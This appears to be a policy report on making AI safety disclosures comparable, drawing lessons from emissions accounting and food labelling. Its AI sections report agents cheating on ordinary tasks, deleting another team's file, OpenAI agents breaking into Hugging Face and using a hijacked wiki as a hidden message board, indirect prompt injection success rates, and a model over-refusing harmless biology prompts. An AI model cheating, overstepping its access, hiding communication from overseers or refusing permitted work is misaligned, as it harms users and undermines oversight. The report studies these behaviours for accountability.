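| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | Repeat runs for an earlier paper | From 46 to 74 percent | Steady |

SecureBio traces the changes in Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 to blocks outside the model, which suggests that the companies adjusted their filters. A reader who compared refusals alone would put Anthropic well ahead of xAI. But in late October Opus 5.5 left more than 60 percent of the harmless and borderline prompts unanswered, while Grok answered nearly all of them. (These prompts are all about biology and some are deliberately close to the line, so the share of everyday questions that Opus 5.5 blocks must be far lower.)

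In the system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, published on 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it had "continued to reduce false positives", meaning harmless requests that its classifiers block. This agrees with SecureBio's results for Opus 5.5, but the statement doesn't include the size of the reduction. Readers therefore can't use it to compare Anthropic with a competitor, or even with itself a month earlier. Anthropic would need to add the rates before and after the reduction, the set of requests used and the date of each test.

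### Counting incidents

Tests before release can't cover everything people will try afterwards, so a disclosure also needs a count of incidents. In *Anthropic report*, Gounder (2026) writes that Anthropic described five cases in September 2026 in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Another developer might report none because it has better safeguards, has fewer biologists among its users, or didn't check. A low count is reassuring only if the developer also reports how much use it monitors and what it counts as an incident.

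If developers also gave the dates of each incident, its discovery and its disclosure, readers could at least see how far behind a developer's count tends to run. Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that it had detected the break-in described earlier, but OpenAI did not reveal until days later that its models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). OpenAI's agents also took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, writes that OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before it became public. Anyone who counted published incidents in the meantime would have missed it.

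Incidents and failed tests also differ in severity. One jailbreak might produce a textbook fact, while another might give anyone detailed help with a whole class of attacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a rating for such failures, modelled on the one security staff use for software flaws. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that it grades them by how much ability the attacker gains, how widely the method works and how easy it is to use. If developers adopted it, they could report counts at each grade instead of a single total.

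### One tester for every model

Some of these problems disappear when one organisation tests everyone's models. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) ran five safety tests on 24 models in *HELM Safety* because developers reported results on a narrow and inconsistent selection of benchmarks. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a later risk index that averages six tests. Two larger projects appeared on 1 December 2026.

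The first is the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, which measures whether models refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones of the same type. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index combines four public tests with a new one, which checks whether models still refuse when faced with common attack methods. The score is an average that gives refusals more weight.

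This kind of average can hide large differences. If the refusal rate counted double, a model that refused 99 percent of harmful requests and answered 60 percent of harmless ones would score 86, as would a model that refused 85 percent and answered 88 percent. A hospital and a biology department might reasonably choose different models, so buyers should look at the two rates separately.

The index starts with harms that nearly everyone condemns. It leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgment or context, and it doesn't yet cover harmful actions by agents. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, filters included, but tests open-weight models, which anyone can download, without safety classifiers. This is realistic, since an attacker can run a downloaded model without filters. But it means the index compares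 products with models alone, and if a company sells an open-weight model behind a good filter, the index doesn't count the filter.

Gray Swan's tracker, the second project, has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. It covers both safeguards against misuse and the behaviour of agents, including how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The cheating test has 25 scenarios, with five runs of each variant. Three of the newest models scored as follows:

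| Model | Chemical safeguards broken, per attempt | Biological safeguards broken, per attempt | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4 percent | 2.9 percent | 0.8 percent |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3 percent | 3.3 percent | 1.1 percent |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7 percent | 6.2 percent | 8.0 percent |

All three rates for breaking the chemical safeguards are for a single attempt, so they understate the risk from an attacker who can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 50 attempts on Astra and 12 on Neon. Attackers who learn from failed attempts would need fewer.

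Cheating rates differ much more across the whole field. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent, while OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. Smaller differences are less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so it may be hardly better than Neon. The interval is presumably this wide because a model that cheats once in a scenario often cheats again when testers repeat it, so the repeats add little information.

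The ranking also changes with the test. Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Faisal writes that attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded in "94.3% of 15 attempts". No whole number of successes out of 15 gives that share, so the figure probably means that at least one of 15 attempts worked in 94.3 percent of cases. If the attempts were independent, that would be about 17 percent per attempt, so comparing 94.3 percent with the per-attempt rates in the table would exaggerate the difference more than fivefold.

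The tracker's scores for chemical and biological safeguards don't count refusals of harmless requests, so an overcautious model scores well. Gray Swan doesn't publish its test questions, so readers can't judge them. It also sells private tests to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself.

Even perfect outside tests could measure only three of the six quantities. SecureBio's repeated tests showed that Grok 4.7 had begun to refuse fewer hazardous prompts, but only xAI knows how much of its traffic the filters cover, when its staff learn of a weakness, and how many incidents they have found.

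## Common units and reporting boundaries: evidence from climate reports

Two developers' incident counts are comparable only if both cover the same models, customers and uses. Companies that report greenhouse gas emissions face a similar problem. Since 2001 they have had a shared set of rules, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, written by an environmental research institute and a business association. The rules set a common unit but leave companies a good deal of choice over what to count.

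### One unit and three scopes

Companies report emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Each greenhouse gas traps a different amount of heat, so a company multiplies its tonnes of each gas by a weight from the UN's panel of climate scientists and adds up the results. Methane's weight is about 28, so a company that emits 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide and 2 tonnes of methane reports about 156 tonnes. That weight compares the warming from the two gases over 100 years, and over 20 years it would be about 80. Nearly every company uses the 100-year weights, so readers can compare totals even if they would prefer a different period.

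The Protocol divides emissions into three scopes:

- Scope 1 covers sources that the company owns or controls, such as its boilers and vehicles.
- Scope 2 covers the generation of the electricity, steam, heating and cooling that it buys.
- Scope 3 covers everything else along the value chain, from suppliers' factories to customers' use of the product, in 15 categories.

According to the Exponential Roadmap Initiative's *GHGP Corporate Standard Requirements* (2026), companies must report at least scopes 1 and 2 and keep them separate.

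A company also has to decide which subsidiaries and joint ventures to include. Suppose it owns 40 percent of a factory that emits 50,000 tonnes a year, but another company runs the factory. Under the "equity share" approach, it counts 40 percent of the emissions, or 20,000 tonnes. Under the "control" approach, it counts nothing, because, as Deloitte's *2.3 Control Approach* explains, a company includes all emissions from operations it controls and none from others. Control can mean operational or financial control, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) describes operational control as the most common choice. The GHG Protocol allows all three options, as long as a company uses the same one throughout, but in November 2025 one of its working groups was discussing whether to drop some of them (GHG Protocol, 2025).

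### Two identical companies with different totals

Suppose that two laptop makers have identical factories, electricity use and suppliers, but only Company A counts its suppliers:

| Tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Own factories and vehicles (scope 1) | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Purchased electricity (scope 2) | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Suppliers (part of scope 3) | 114,000 | Left out |
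| Reported total | 124,000 | 10,000 |

Company B appears to be 92 percent cleaner. If Company A persuaded its suppliers to halve their emissions, it would still report nearly seven times as much as B. The proportions are realistic. *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains* cites a 2021 finding by the non-profit CDP (formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project) that scope 3 emissions average 11.4 times the other two scopes combined. CDP collects climate questionnaires from companies.

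Readers who see only the totals will rank the two companies wrongly. If each scope is listed separately, they can compare scopes 1 and 2 and notice that B has left out scope 3. Company B could also lower its total without reducing emissions, by selling a factory and buying the same parts from the new owner. The factory's emissions would move from scope 1 to scope 3, which B doesn't count.

Even a single scope can have two correct values. A company can calculate its scope 2 emissions from the average emissions of its local grid, or it can count its contracts for renewable power and report a much lower figure. Under the Protocol, companies should report both. Carbon Market Watch's *2025 Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor* (2025) criticises technology companies for widely preferring the contract-based figure, which makes it hard to see how their emissions are growing.

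### From voluntary recommendations to binding rules

Investors wanted to know about climate risks as well as emissions. In 2015 the G20's finance ministers turned to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, and the board set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD). In 2017 the task force recommended that companies report under four headings: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. Companies could endorse the recommendations without following all of them. The Financial Stability Board's *2021 Status Report* found that, on average, only one in three of the companies it reviewed disclosed information in line with the recommendations.

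The foundation behind the accounting standards used in most countries set up the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) in 2021. In June 2023, the ISSB issued IFRS S2, which turned the recommendations into a standard. IFRS S2 keeps the four headings and requires companies to report all three scopes of emissions, normally measured under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. Companies must also separate the emissions of the group in their financial accounts from those of other businesses in which they hold a stake, which addresses the problem of part-owned factories. The standard binds companies only where a government adopts it.

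The EU's own standards also cover all three scopes. They address both how a company affects the climate and how the climate affects its finances, whereas IFRS S2 focuses on what investors need. Large listed companies began reporting under the EU standards in 2025, but in early 2026 the EU limited the requirement to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover.

The United States has no federal climate disclosure rule in force. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted rules in 2024, suspended them before they took effect, and proposed rescinding them in 2026, according to 3BL Media's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Climate Disclosure Rules*. Public pension managers objected that the disclosures contain valuable information they can't always get elsewhere (Chemnick, 2026, *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*).

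California went further with SB 253, which required companies with more than $1 billion in revenue that do business in the state to report scopes 1 and 2 by 10 November 2026. A day before the deadline, a federal appeals court let that requirement stand for now but held that the scope 3 requirement, due in 2027, was probably unconstitutional. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that scope 3 data belong to third parties, so companies would have to collect them from suppliers or estimate them, and the court considered neither method accurate enough to justify compelling companies to speak. The court also ruled against a second law, SB 261, because it would make companies predict uncertain events and judge how climate change should influence their strategy.

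The ruling is preliminary, and WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) warns that all of SB 253 could be invalidated if a lower court finds that the scope 3 requirement can't be separated from the rest. The court's distinction still matters for AI because a developer's count of its own security incidents looks like a scope 1 figure, while a forecast of the harm its model might do to society looks more like the reports under SB 261.

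### Effects of a British reporting law

A 2013 British regulation required listed companies to state their total scope 1 and scope 2 emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared companies under this regulation with listed companies in other EU countries, before and after it took effect. The sample had 127 companies, 24 of them British, and the emissions data covered 2009 to 2018 and had been checked by outside verifiers for the EU's carbon market. After the regulation, the British companies cut their scope 1 emissions by about 8 percent relative to the others, without a significant change in their gross margins.

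Each plant's emissions were already public, but before 2013 an outsider who wanted a company's total had to find its plants in a register and add them up. If the regulation caused the fall, publishing a total that people could easily find and compare put pressure on companies even though it contained little new information.

This result calls for caution because twenty-four companies is a small group and the regulation introduced other environmental reporting at the same time. The researchers also had data only for scope 1 emissions at European plants, so they couldn't tell whether some companies had moved polluting work to suppliers or to other continents. The size of the effect is uncertain too. An earlier version of the paper by Downar and colleagues put it at 14 to 18 percent, and Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, estimated about 16 percent for the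 same law. The 8 percent figure is more credible than Jouvenot and Krueger's, which relied on voluntary reports to CDP and commercial estimates rather than on verified data.

### Selective and missing figures

Voluntary reporting has a weaker record. *Cheap talk and cherry-picking* (2022) concludes that companies' support for the TCFD is "mostly cheap talk". For that paper, Bingler, Kraus and Leippold trained a language model, ClimateBERT, to find climate information in company reports and sort it under the TCFD's four headings. They applied it to six years of annual reports from more than 800 companies that supported the TCFD's recommendations. Between 2017 and 2020, the share of the reports devoted to climate information rose by only about 1.9 percentage points. Most of the increase concerned governance and risk management, which a company can describe without revealing how exposed it is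 to climate risk. Outside energy and utilities, companies disclosed very little about strategy or about metrics and targets, the two headings that investors need most.

Bingler and colleagues contrast their 1.9 points with the TCFD's own estimate of 6.0 points, but the two figures aren't comparable because the TCFD counted whether companies disclosed an item at all and included companies that had not endorsed its recommendations. The finding about which headings grew is stronger evidence of selective disclosure. In France, where the law required large financial institutions to report climate risks, companies disclosed more overall and much more on strategy and metrics. French companies may differ in other ways, so the law isn't the only possible explanation.

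A larger follow-up, *Cheap Talk in Corporate Climate Commitments* (2024), used 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020 to measure how many climate commitments were imprecise. According to a summary by PRI, an investor network, companies that supported the TCFD made more vague commitments, while those that investors pressed directly through the Climate Action 100+ campaign made fewer. Endorsing a common form evidently does little unless someone follows up on the answers.

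Even companies that report numbers leave a lot out. Klaaßen and Stoll (2021), in *Harmonizing corporate carbon footprints*, examined 56 large technology companies that had published a total of 360 million tonnes in their own reports for 2019. After filling the gaps in scope 3, they arrived at 751 million. They found three kinds of gap:

| Gap | What they found | Increase for 22 software companies | Increase for 34 hardware companies |
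|---|---|---|---|
| The company told CDP more than it published | 68 percent of software companies and 38 percent of hardware companies | 60 percent | 31 percent |
| A figure covered only part of its category | 15 percent of 380 figures | 19 percent | 24 percent |
| A whole category was missing | 282 categories | 20 percent | 55 percent |

The increases are relative to what the companies originally reported, so together they roughly double the total in both industries. Increases in individual companies' footprints varied far more, from 0.06 percent to a factor of 185, so doubling every figure would not correct a ranking.

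The total of 751 million tonnes is an estimate. Klaaßen and Stoll replaced missing figures with the median for similar companies, and they assumed that a category mattered unless the company said it had no such emissions. This could overstate some footprints. But the first kind of gap needs no estimate, because the companies had already given CDP the higher figures.

### Digital tags

A digital tag identifies a single figure, whereas the codes in drug labels identify whole sections. For example, a tag can label the number 4,000 as Company A's scope 1 emissions for a particular year, in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The SEC began requiring tags in companies' financial statements in 2009, so an analyst can now download one item, such as revenue, for thousands of companies at once. The ISSB published tags for its standards in 2024.

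Climate researchers have shown how much work is needed when reports lack tags. Bingler and colleagues needed more than 17,000 hand-labelled sentences to train ClimateBERT, and the model could only sort text by topic. Downar and colleagues started with a register's structured records of 14,003 plants, but still needed a separate project's list of owners to link plants to companies, because the register didn't identify the ultimate parent.

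Tags save time, but they don't make unlike figures comparable. If Companies A and B both tagged their last line as "total emissions", software would put 124,000 beside 10,000 without warning. Companies can also invent a tag when no standard one fits, and software can't match invented tags across companies. In AI disclosures, each tagged test score or incident count would therefore need further tags for the model version, safeguards and uses that the figure covers.

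### The boundary of an AI safety report

Suppose two AI developers each had three serious incidents last year: one in its public chatbot, one during internal testing and one in a customer's product. The first developer counts only the chatbot incident and reports one, while the second reports all three. The more open developer then looks three times as dangerous, just as Company A looked more polluting because it counted its suppliers' emissions.

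Cases from 2025 and 2026 show where AI developers' boundaries can differ:

| What a report may leave out | Example | What the developer should state |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use and testing | The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had not been released | Whether the figures include unreleased models and use by staff |
| Later updates | Claude Opus 5.5 began answering many more harmless and borderline biology prompts within about a week | The version and date behind each figure, and which changes lead to new tests |
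| Products built on the model | Most products in the AI Agent Index had no published safety results of their own, although the model inside often had a system card | Which products the developer tested, as opposed to the model alone |
| Versions with fewer safeguards | An early GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests on one biology task when its classifiers were off | Who can use such versions, with separate results for each |
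| Sales through other companies | Cloud providers sell Claude through their own services | Which of these channels the developer monitors |

Laws differ on whether a developer must report on internal use, but any developer can state whether its figures include it.

Shared control creates the same problem for AI as for the part-owned factory. When a cloud provider sells another company's model, each company could assume the other is monitoring for misuse. A control rule would settle this by requiring whoever operates a safeguard to report how well it works, and the model's developer to list the channels where it operates no safeguards. For models that anyone can download, that list would include every copy running outside the developer's own systems.

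A wider reporting boundary isn't always better. A developer can count incidents in its own service but may know little about what happens inside a customer's product, just as a laptop maker has to estimate its suppliers' emissions. Adding a guess about customers' incidents to the developer's own count would make the total less reliable than the count alone, so the developer should report the two separately, as companies do with emissions scopes.

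Developers will also change their reporting boundaries over time. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a company that buys or sells a large business recalculates its baseline year's emissions so that the change in ownership doesn't look like a change in emissions. An AI developer that starts counting internal incidents should likewise recalculate last year's figure, because otherwise its fuller reporting will make it look more careless.

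### Risks without a common unit

AI developers can adopt these boundary rules, but they have no common unit like the tonne. Downar and colleagues point out that emissions are unusual among the social and environmental matters that companies report, because they involve physical measurements and an agreed way to combine different gases. Labour practices, for example, have no accepted measure, which makes improvement hard to establish and outside checks difficult. AI safety is closer to labour practices than to emissions. There is no agreed way to combine the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons into one figure, and nobody can measure the chance of either the way an engineer calculates emissions from fuel use.

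Expected harm would be the most natural common unit for AI risk. SaferAI has proposed that developers state their risk tolerance as a probability and a severity, which can be multiplied to give expected harm. If one developer estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that its model would contribute to a million deaths, it would report 100 expected deaths a year. A rival that put the chance at 1 in a million would report one. This would put both threats and safeguards on a single scale. But neither developer has seen such an event, so the hundredfold difference could come entirely from the rival's optimism, and the developer with the most optimistic forecasters would look safest.

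Training compute, the number of calculations used to build a model, is measurable, but it does not show which models are safer. It would be the same for a model behind strong filters and for an identical model that anyone could download without them. It can still help to decide which models need a report.

FAR.AI measured an attacker's cost in dollars, which reflects safeguards but not what the attacker gets for the money. Getting help with a deadly virus for $300 is a very different failure from getting help with crashing a website for the same price.

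Incident counts have the advantage of recording actual events. But even with thorough monitoring, a count of zero is weak evidence about a disaster that might happen once in 50 years.

Each of these measures can still help readers compare developers on a single kind of threat. Even without agreed weights for greenhouse gases, a company could report its tonnes of carbon dioxide and methane separately, and readers could compare each figure with a rival's. AI developers could likewise report the effort needed to break their biological safeguards and their cyber safeguards, as long as they used the same tests and didn't add the two figures together. Rating firms that combine unlike things into one score often disagree about the same company.

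## Summary symbols and the meaning of silence: evidence from nutrition labels

Most packaged foods in the United States carry a Nutrition Facts panel, a table of figures on the back or side of the pack. Regulators in several countries have added a simple summary symbol to the front. Researchers have studied how shoppers use both kinds of label and what they conclude when a product has none.

### The panel and the serving size

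The panel dates from the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990. A review from the Mercatus Center, a US research institute, explains that the act let the FDA require nutrition labels on most of the foods it regulates and control claims such as "low fat". According to FindLaw's *The New Food Label*, most of the rules took effect in 1994.

Every panel lists the main nutrients in a fixed order, so a shopper can find sodium in the same place on two packets. Each nutrient has a fixed unit, such as grams for fat and milligrams for sodium. The amounts are per serving, and a company must base its serving size on a reference amount, which the FDA sets for each type of food from data on how much people usually eat at a time.

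Without a reference amount, a company could improve its figures by choosing a smaller serving. Suppose that two companies sell granola:

| | Granola A | Granola B |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar in 100 grams | 24 grams | 18 grams |
| Serving that the company chose | 30 grams | 60 grams |
| Sugar per serving | 7.2 grams | 10.8 grams |

A contains a third more sugar than B, but its label shows a third less. If both companies used a 60-gram serving, A's label would have to show 14.4 grams of sugar.

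Rounding makes the choice of serving size matter even more. A US label can show 0 grams of trans fat, an especially harmful kind of fat, if a serving contains less than half a gram. If a biscuit has 0.6 grams in a 30-gram serving, its label can't show zero. If the serving were 15 grams, it would contain 0.3 grams and the label could show zero, but someone who ate ten of these servings would still get 3 grams.

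Reference amounts also need updating as habits change. In 2016 the FDA raised the reference amount for ice cream from half a cup to two-thirds of a cup. The calories per serving went up by a third for the same ice cream, so readers had to convert between serving sizes to compare an old label with a new one.

Comparable figures are of little use to shoppers who don't know which ones matter. Under the 1990 act, the FDA also barred health claims on foods with more than a set amount of total fat. Cooking oil is all fat, so after May 1993 no brand's label could explain that oils low in saturated fat were better for the heart. *The Importance of Nutrition Labeling and Health Claim Regulation on Product Choice* (Mathios, 1998) examined sales in 20 supermarkets in New York State and found that shoppers then moved towards oils with more saturated fat. Virtually all the oils already had nutrition labels,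 so shoppers still had the figures but had lost the explanation. A comparison over time can't rule out other causes, but this one suggests that a table needs a line on why each figure matters.

### Four symbols in 60 French supermarkets

Many shoppers ignore the nutrition panel. *The Decline in Consumer Use of Food Nutrition Labels, 1995–2006*, from the USDA Economic Research Service, reports that use of the panel's information on calories, fat, cholesterol and sodium fell by about 10 percentage points over the decade. Supporters of front-of-pack symbols hope the symbols will reach people who won't study a table.

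In 2016 the French health authorities asked researchers to test four competing symbols in real shops. *Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases* (Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial, which took place in 60 randomly chosen supermarkets from three chains. Ten used each symbol and 20 used none. Over ten weeks, staff put 1.9 million stickers on 1,266 products: breads, pastries, canned meals and fresh prepared foods such as pizzas. The researchers used loyalty-card records of nearly 1.7 million purchases to compare the last six weeks of the trial with the same weeks of 2015.

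Each shopper's basket received a score on a British scale that runs from −15 (healthiest) to 40 (least healthy), so a lower score is an improvement. Shoppers in some stores were also asked to rank three products by nutritional quality, first using the table on the back of the pack and later using the symbol. The laboratory figures below come from an earlier experiment by Crosetto and colleagues.

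| Symbol | What it shows | Change in basket score, laboratory | Change in basket score, supermarkets | Correct rankings, from the back table and then from the symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutri-Score | One grade from A to E, on a green-to-orange scale | −2.65 | −0.142 | 56 and 89 percent |
| Nutri-Couleurs | Amounts of several nutrients, each in green, amber or red | −1.40 | −0.115 | 61 and 28 percent |
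| SENS | One of four coloured triangles, with advice on how often to eat the food | −0.81 | −0.062 | 65 and 79 percent |
| Nutri-Repère | Amounts of several nutrients, with blue bars | −1.02 | −0.024 | 61 and 21 percent |

Nutri-Score did best. It raised purchases of the healthiest third of products by about 14 percent, but the base was small, so this was roughly one extra purchase per 48 shoppers in each food category over six weeks. It had no clear effect on purchases of the least healthy third. None of the four changes in basket score was statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

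Dubois and colleagues found that Nutri-Score improved the basket's average score by 0.142 points, or 0.02 standard deviations, which is a small effect. They also describe it as a 2.5 percent improvement, because the average score was 5.61. That percentage depends on where the scale starts, which is arbitrary. If the same scale ran from 0 to 55, the average would be 20.61 and the improvement would be 0.7 percent, but still 0.02 standard deviations.

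The effects were on average 17 times larger in the laboratory than in the supermarkets. Crosetto and colleagues had asked people to shop from a paper catalogue, then again minutes later from the same catalogue with a symbol on every product. Participants had to buy some of what they chose, but they knew researchers were watching and had just seen the symbols appear. Supermarket shoppers made habitual purchases and found stickers only on the products of companies that had agreed to take part. Other researchers had used the laboratory results to estimate that Nutri-Score could prevent about 7,680 deaths from diet-related disease in France. The estimate would be far lower with the supermarket results.

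The laboratory experiment correctly identified the best design, which suggests that such experiments are better for choosing between designs than for predicting how much a design will achieve. *Nutrition Info and Other Front-of-Package Labels and Simulated Food and Beverage Purchases*, a later trial with 5,636 US adults, found that participants chose healthier foods with symbols that graded products from least to most healthy than with the FDA's proposed "Nutrition Info" label. Its ranking of the two designs is therefore probably right, but the size of the difference may not carry over to real shops.

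The ranking test favoured Nutri-Score in two ways. The researchers decided which rankings were correct using the British scale from which Nutri-Score was adapted. That scale also measures nutrients per 100 grams, while Nutri-Couleurs and Nutri-Repère show them per suggested portion. Because the portions differed, shoppers could read those two symbols accurately and still give a ranking that the researchers counted as wrong. With Nutri-Repère, 21 percent ranked the foods correctly, barely more than the 17 percent expected from guessing.

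Nutri-Score worked mainly on fresh prepared foods, which differ most in nutritional quality, and did little for breads, which are all fairly similar. To have an effect, a label may also need to contain information that shoppers didn't expect. *Identifying Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Behavior* found that compulsory warning labels in Chile reduced demand for some breakfast cereals. Its results were inconclusive for cookies and for chocolate, which most people already know is sugary.

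### Effects on recipes

Labels can improve diets even if shoppers ignore them, because companies may change their recipes to avoid a bad figure. Shangguan and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices*, combined 60 studies and estimated the two effects separately:

| Who changed | What changed | Average change |
|---|---|---|
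| Buyers | Energy intake | 6.6 percent lower |
| Buyers | Total fat intake | 10.6 percent lower |
| Manufacturers | Sodium in products | 8.9 percent lower |
| Manufacturers | Artificial trans fat in products | 64.3 percent lower |

The trans fat figure is by far the largest, but it comes from only three studies, and the sodium figure comes from four. Shangguan and colleagues found no significant change in several other ingredients, including saturated fat, so labels don't lead manufacturers to improve everything. Trans fat may have been a special case, because companies could often replace it without customers noticing.

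Trans fat labels in the United States offer similar evidence. The FDA (2003) required companies to list trans fat from January 2006. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) cites the food industry's estimate that it had cut the trans fat in its products by 86 percent by 2015. Labels can't be credited with the whole reduction, since New York and other cities banned trans fat from restaurants in the same period. Companies also had a reason to stop cutting once a serving contained just under half a gram.

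The French trial couldn't measure this kind of effect because ten weeks is too short for manufacturers to redesign a product. Its disappointing results therefore understate what a permanent label might achieve.

### How silence can come to mean the worst

Under European rules, food companies can decline to use a front-of-pack symbol. Economists have an argument, known as "unraveling", that good companies would disclose anyway and eventually force almost everyone else to follow.

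Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may keep quiet but may not lie. If the seller says there are at least six, a sensible buyer concludes there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. If the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes the box is empty.

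The same reasoning works with several sellers. Suppose five companies make products with quality scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Buyers know these scores but not which company has which, and they pay in proportion to the quality they expect.

| Round | Scores of the silent companies | Quality that buyers expect from them | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 50 | 90 and 70 |
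| 2 | 50, 30, 10 | 30 | 50 |
| 3 | 30, 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | Nobody |

In the end only the worst company stays silent, so buyers can infer its score from its silence. But if disclosure costs a company the equivalent of 15 points, the process stops in the third round, because the company with a score of 30 would net 15 by disclosing and gets 20 by staying silent. Buyers who assumed that both silent companies had the lowest score would then be wrong about one of them.

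*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves the result for a salesman with many pieces of information, provided the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few items. The salesman then presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer can conclude only that the rest are no better. A system card that highlights five good results out of 50 would fit this case.

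Companies may also say nothing because they don't know what their audience wants, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) points out. Or they may avoid measuring quality so that nobody can ask for the result.

### Salad dressings and a guessing game

Salad dressings offered a real-world test of unraveling, because their nutrition labels were voluntary before the 1990 act and compulsory afterwards. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, combined label information with supermarket sales from both periods. Before the change, every low-fat dressing had a nutrition label and most of the fattier ones did not, so companies with good news did disclose it. But unraveling was incomplete, and the unlabelled dressings still varied widely in fat content.

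After labels became compulsory, sales of the dressings highest in fat fell significantly. If shoppers had already assumed the worst about every unlabelled dressing, they would have learned nothing from the new labels on these. The fashion for low-fat diets at the time could explain some of the fall, but it is hard to explain fully unless many shoppers had been too trusting of unlabelled dressings.

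Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, found the same mistake in a laboratory game. In each of 45 rounds, one player saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or stay silent. The other player then guessed the number. Guessers earned more for accuracy, and the players who saw the numbers earned more when the guess was high. If everyone reasoned as Grossman's apple buyers do, guessers would treat silence as a 1.

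Players revealed a 4 or a 5 nearly every time, a 3 in 89 percent of cases, a 2 in 41 percent and a 1 in 6 percent. The hidden numbers averaged 1.58, but guessers put them at 2.02 on average, so players with a 2 had nothing to gain by revealing it. Assuming that a hidden number is the worst possible, a 1, can also be a mistake when other guessers don't assume this, since the best guess was about 1.5.

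Jin and colleagues then tried to improve the guesses. Telling players the average of the revealed numbers made no difference. Showing them how often people had revealed and hidden each number improved the guesses and led to more disclosure. In the French supermarkets, where shoppers had no such information, Dubois and colleagues found no sign that they drew any conclusion from a missing sticker.

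### Grades, units and empty fields in AI disclosures

A summary symbol for AI would mainly help people with little time, such as a small business owner choosing among a dozen chatbots. Researchers, officials and companies that build products on a model need the full table, because they have to know which risk caused a poor grade. Both groups can use the same disclosure if anyone can recalculate the grade from the table using a published rule. Some organisations already give AI companies letter grades, but a grade for one product and one risk would be closer to Nutri-Score.

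The French results suggest that a grade is most useful where products differ widely. Cheating by AI agents is a good candidate for a grade, since Gray Swan's rates ranged from under 1 percent to over 60 percent of runs. A grade would add little where all the leading models score within a few points of each other.

Developers can make their results look better by choosing the unit, just as the maker of granola A did with its serving. Suppose one developer reports 2 harmful answers per 1,000 messages and another reports 10 per 1,000 conversations. If conversations average ten messages, the first developer's model gives 20 harmful answers per 1,000 conversations, twice as many as the second's, although its published figure is only a fifth as large. The choice of unit can make an even bigger difference for agents. An agent that breaks a rule in 1 step out of 1,000 would break a rule at least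 once in about 18 percent of 200-step tasks, if the steps were independent.

AI disclosures need reference amounts, such as a conversation of ten messages or a task of 200 steps, and developers shouldn't set their own. As people give agents longer tasks, the reference task will have to get longer too.

A standard disclosure field could change developers' behaviour even if few customers read it, as the trans fat line apparently did for food companies. But developers might also train a model to do well on the named test without making it safer in general, much as a baker could cut trans fat to just below half a gram per serving, which US labels round down to zero. Keeping the test questions secret would reduce this temptation.

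An empty field suggests a bad result only if readers have good reason to think that the developer has the figure, that it could publish it easily and safely, and that outsiders could catch a lie. A missing confidence interval meets these conditions fairly well, because anyone with the test results can calculate one. A careful developer might withhold a sample question about biological weapons, so its absence doesn't suggest a bad result. A missing rate for blocked harmless requests is ambiguous, because safety researchers and customers may want different things from a filter and a developer may prefer not to annoy either.

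How much a reader can infer from silence also depends on how many other developers disclose. Suppose half of all developers have good results on some test. If 90 percent of those with good results and 30 percent of those with bad results publish them, 70 of every 80 silent developers have bad results, or 87.5 percent. If only 5 percent and 1 percent publish, the share is 51 percent, so a reader learns almost nothing from silence. The second case is closer to the Chinese releases that SemiAnalysis reviewed, about 95 percent of which had no safety disclosure.

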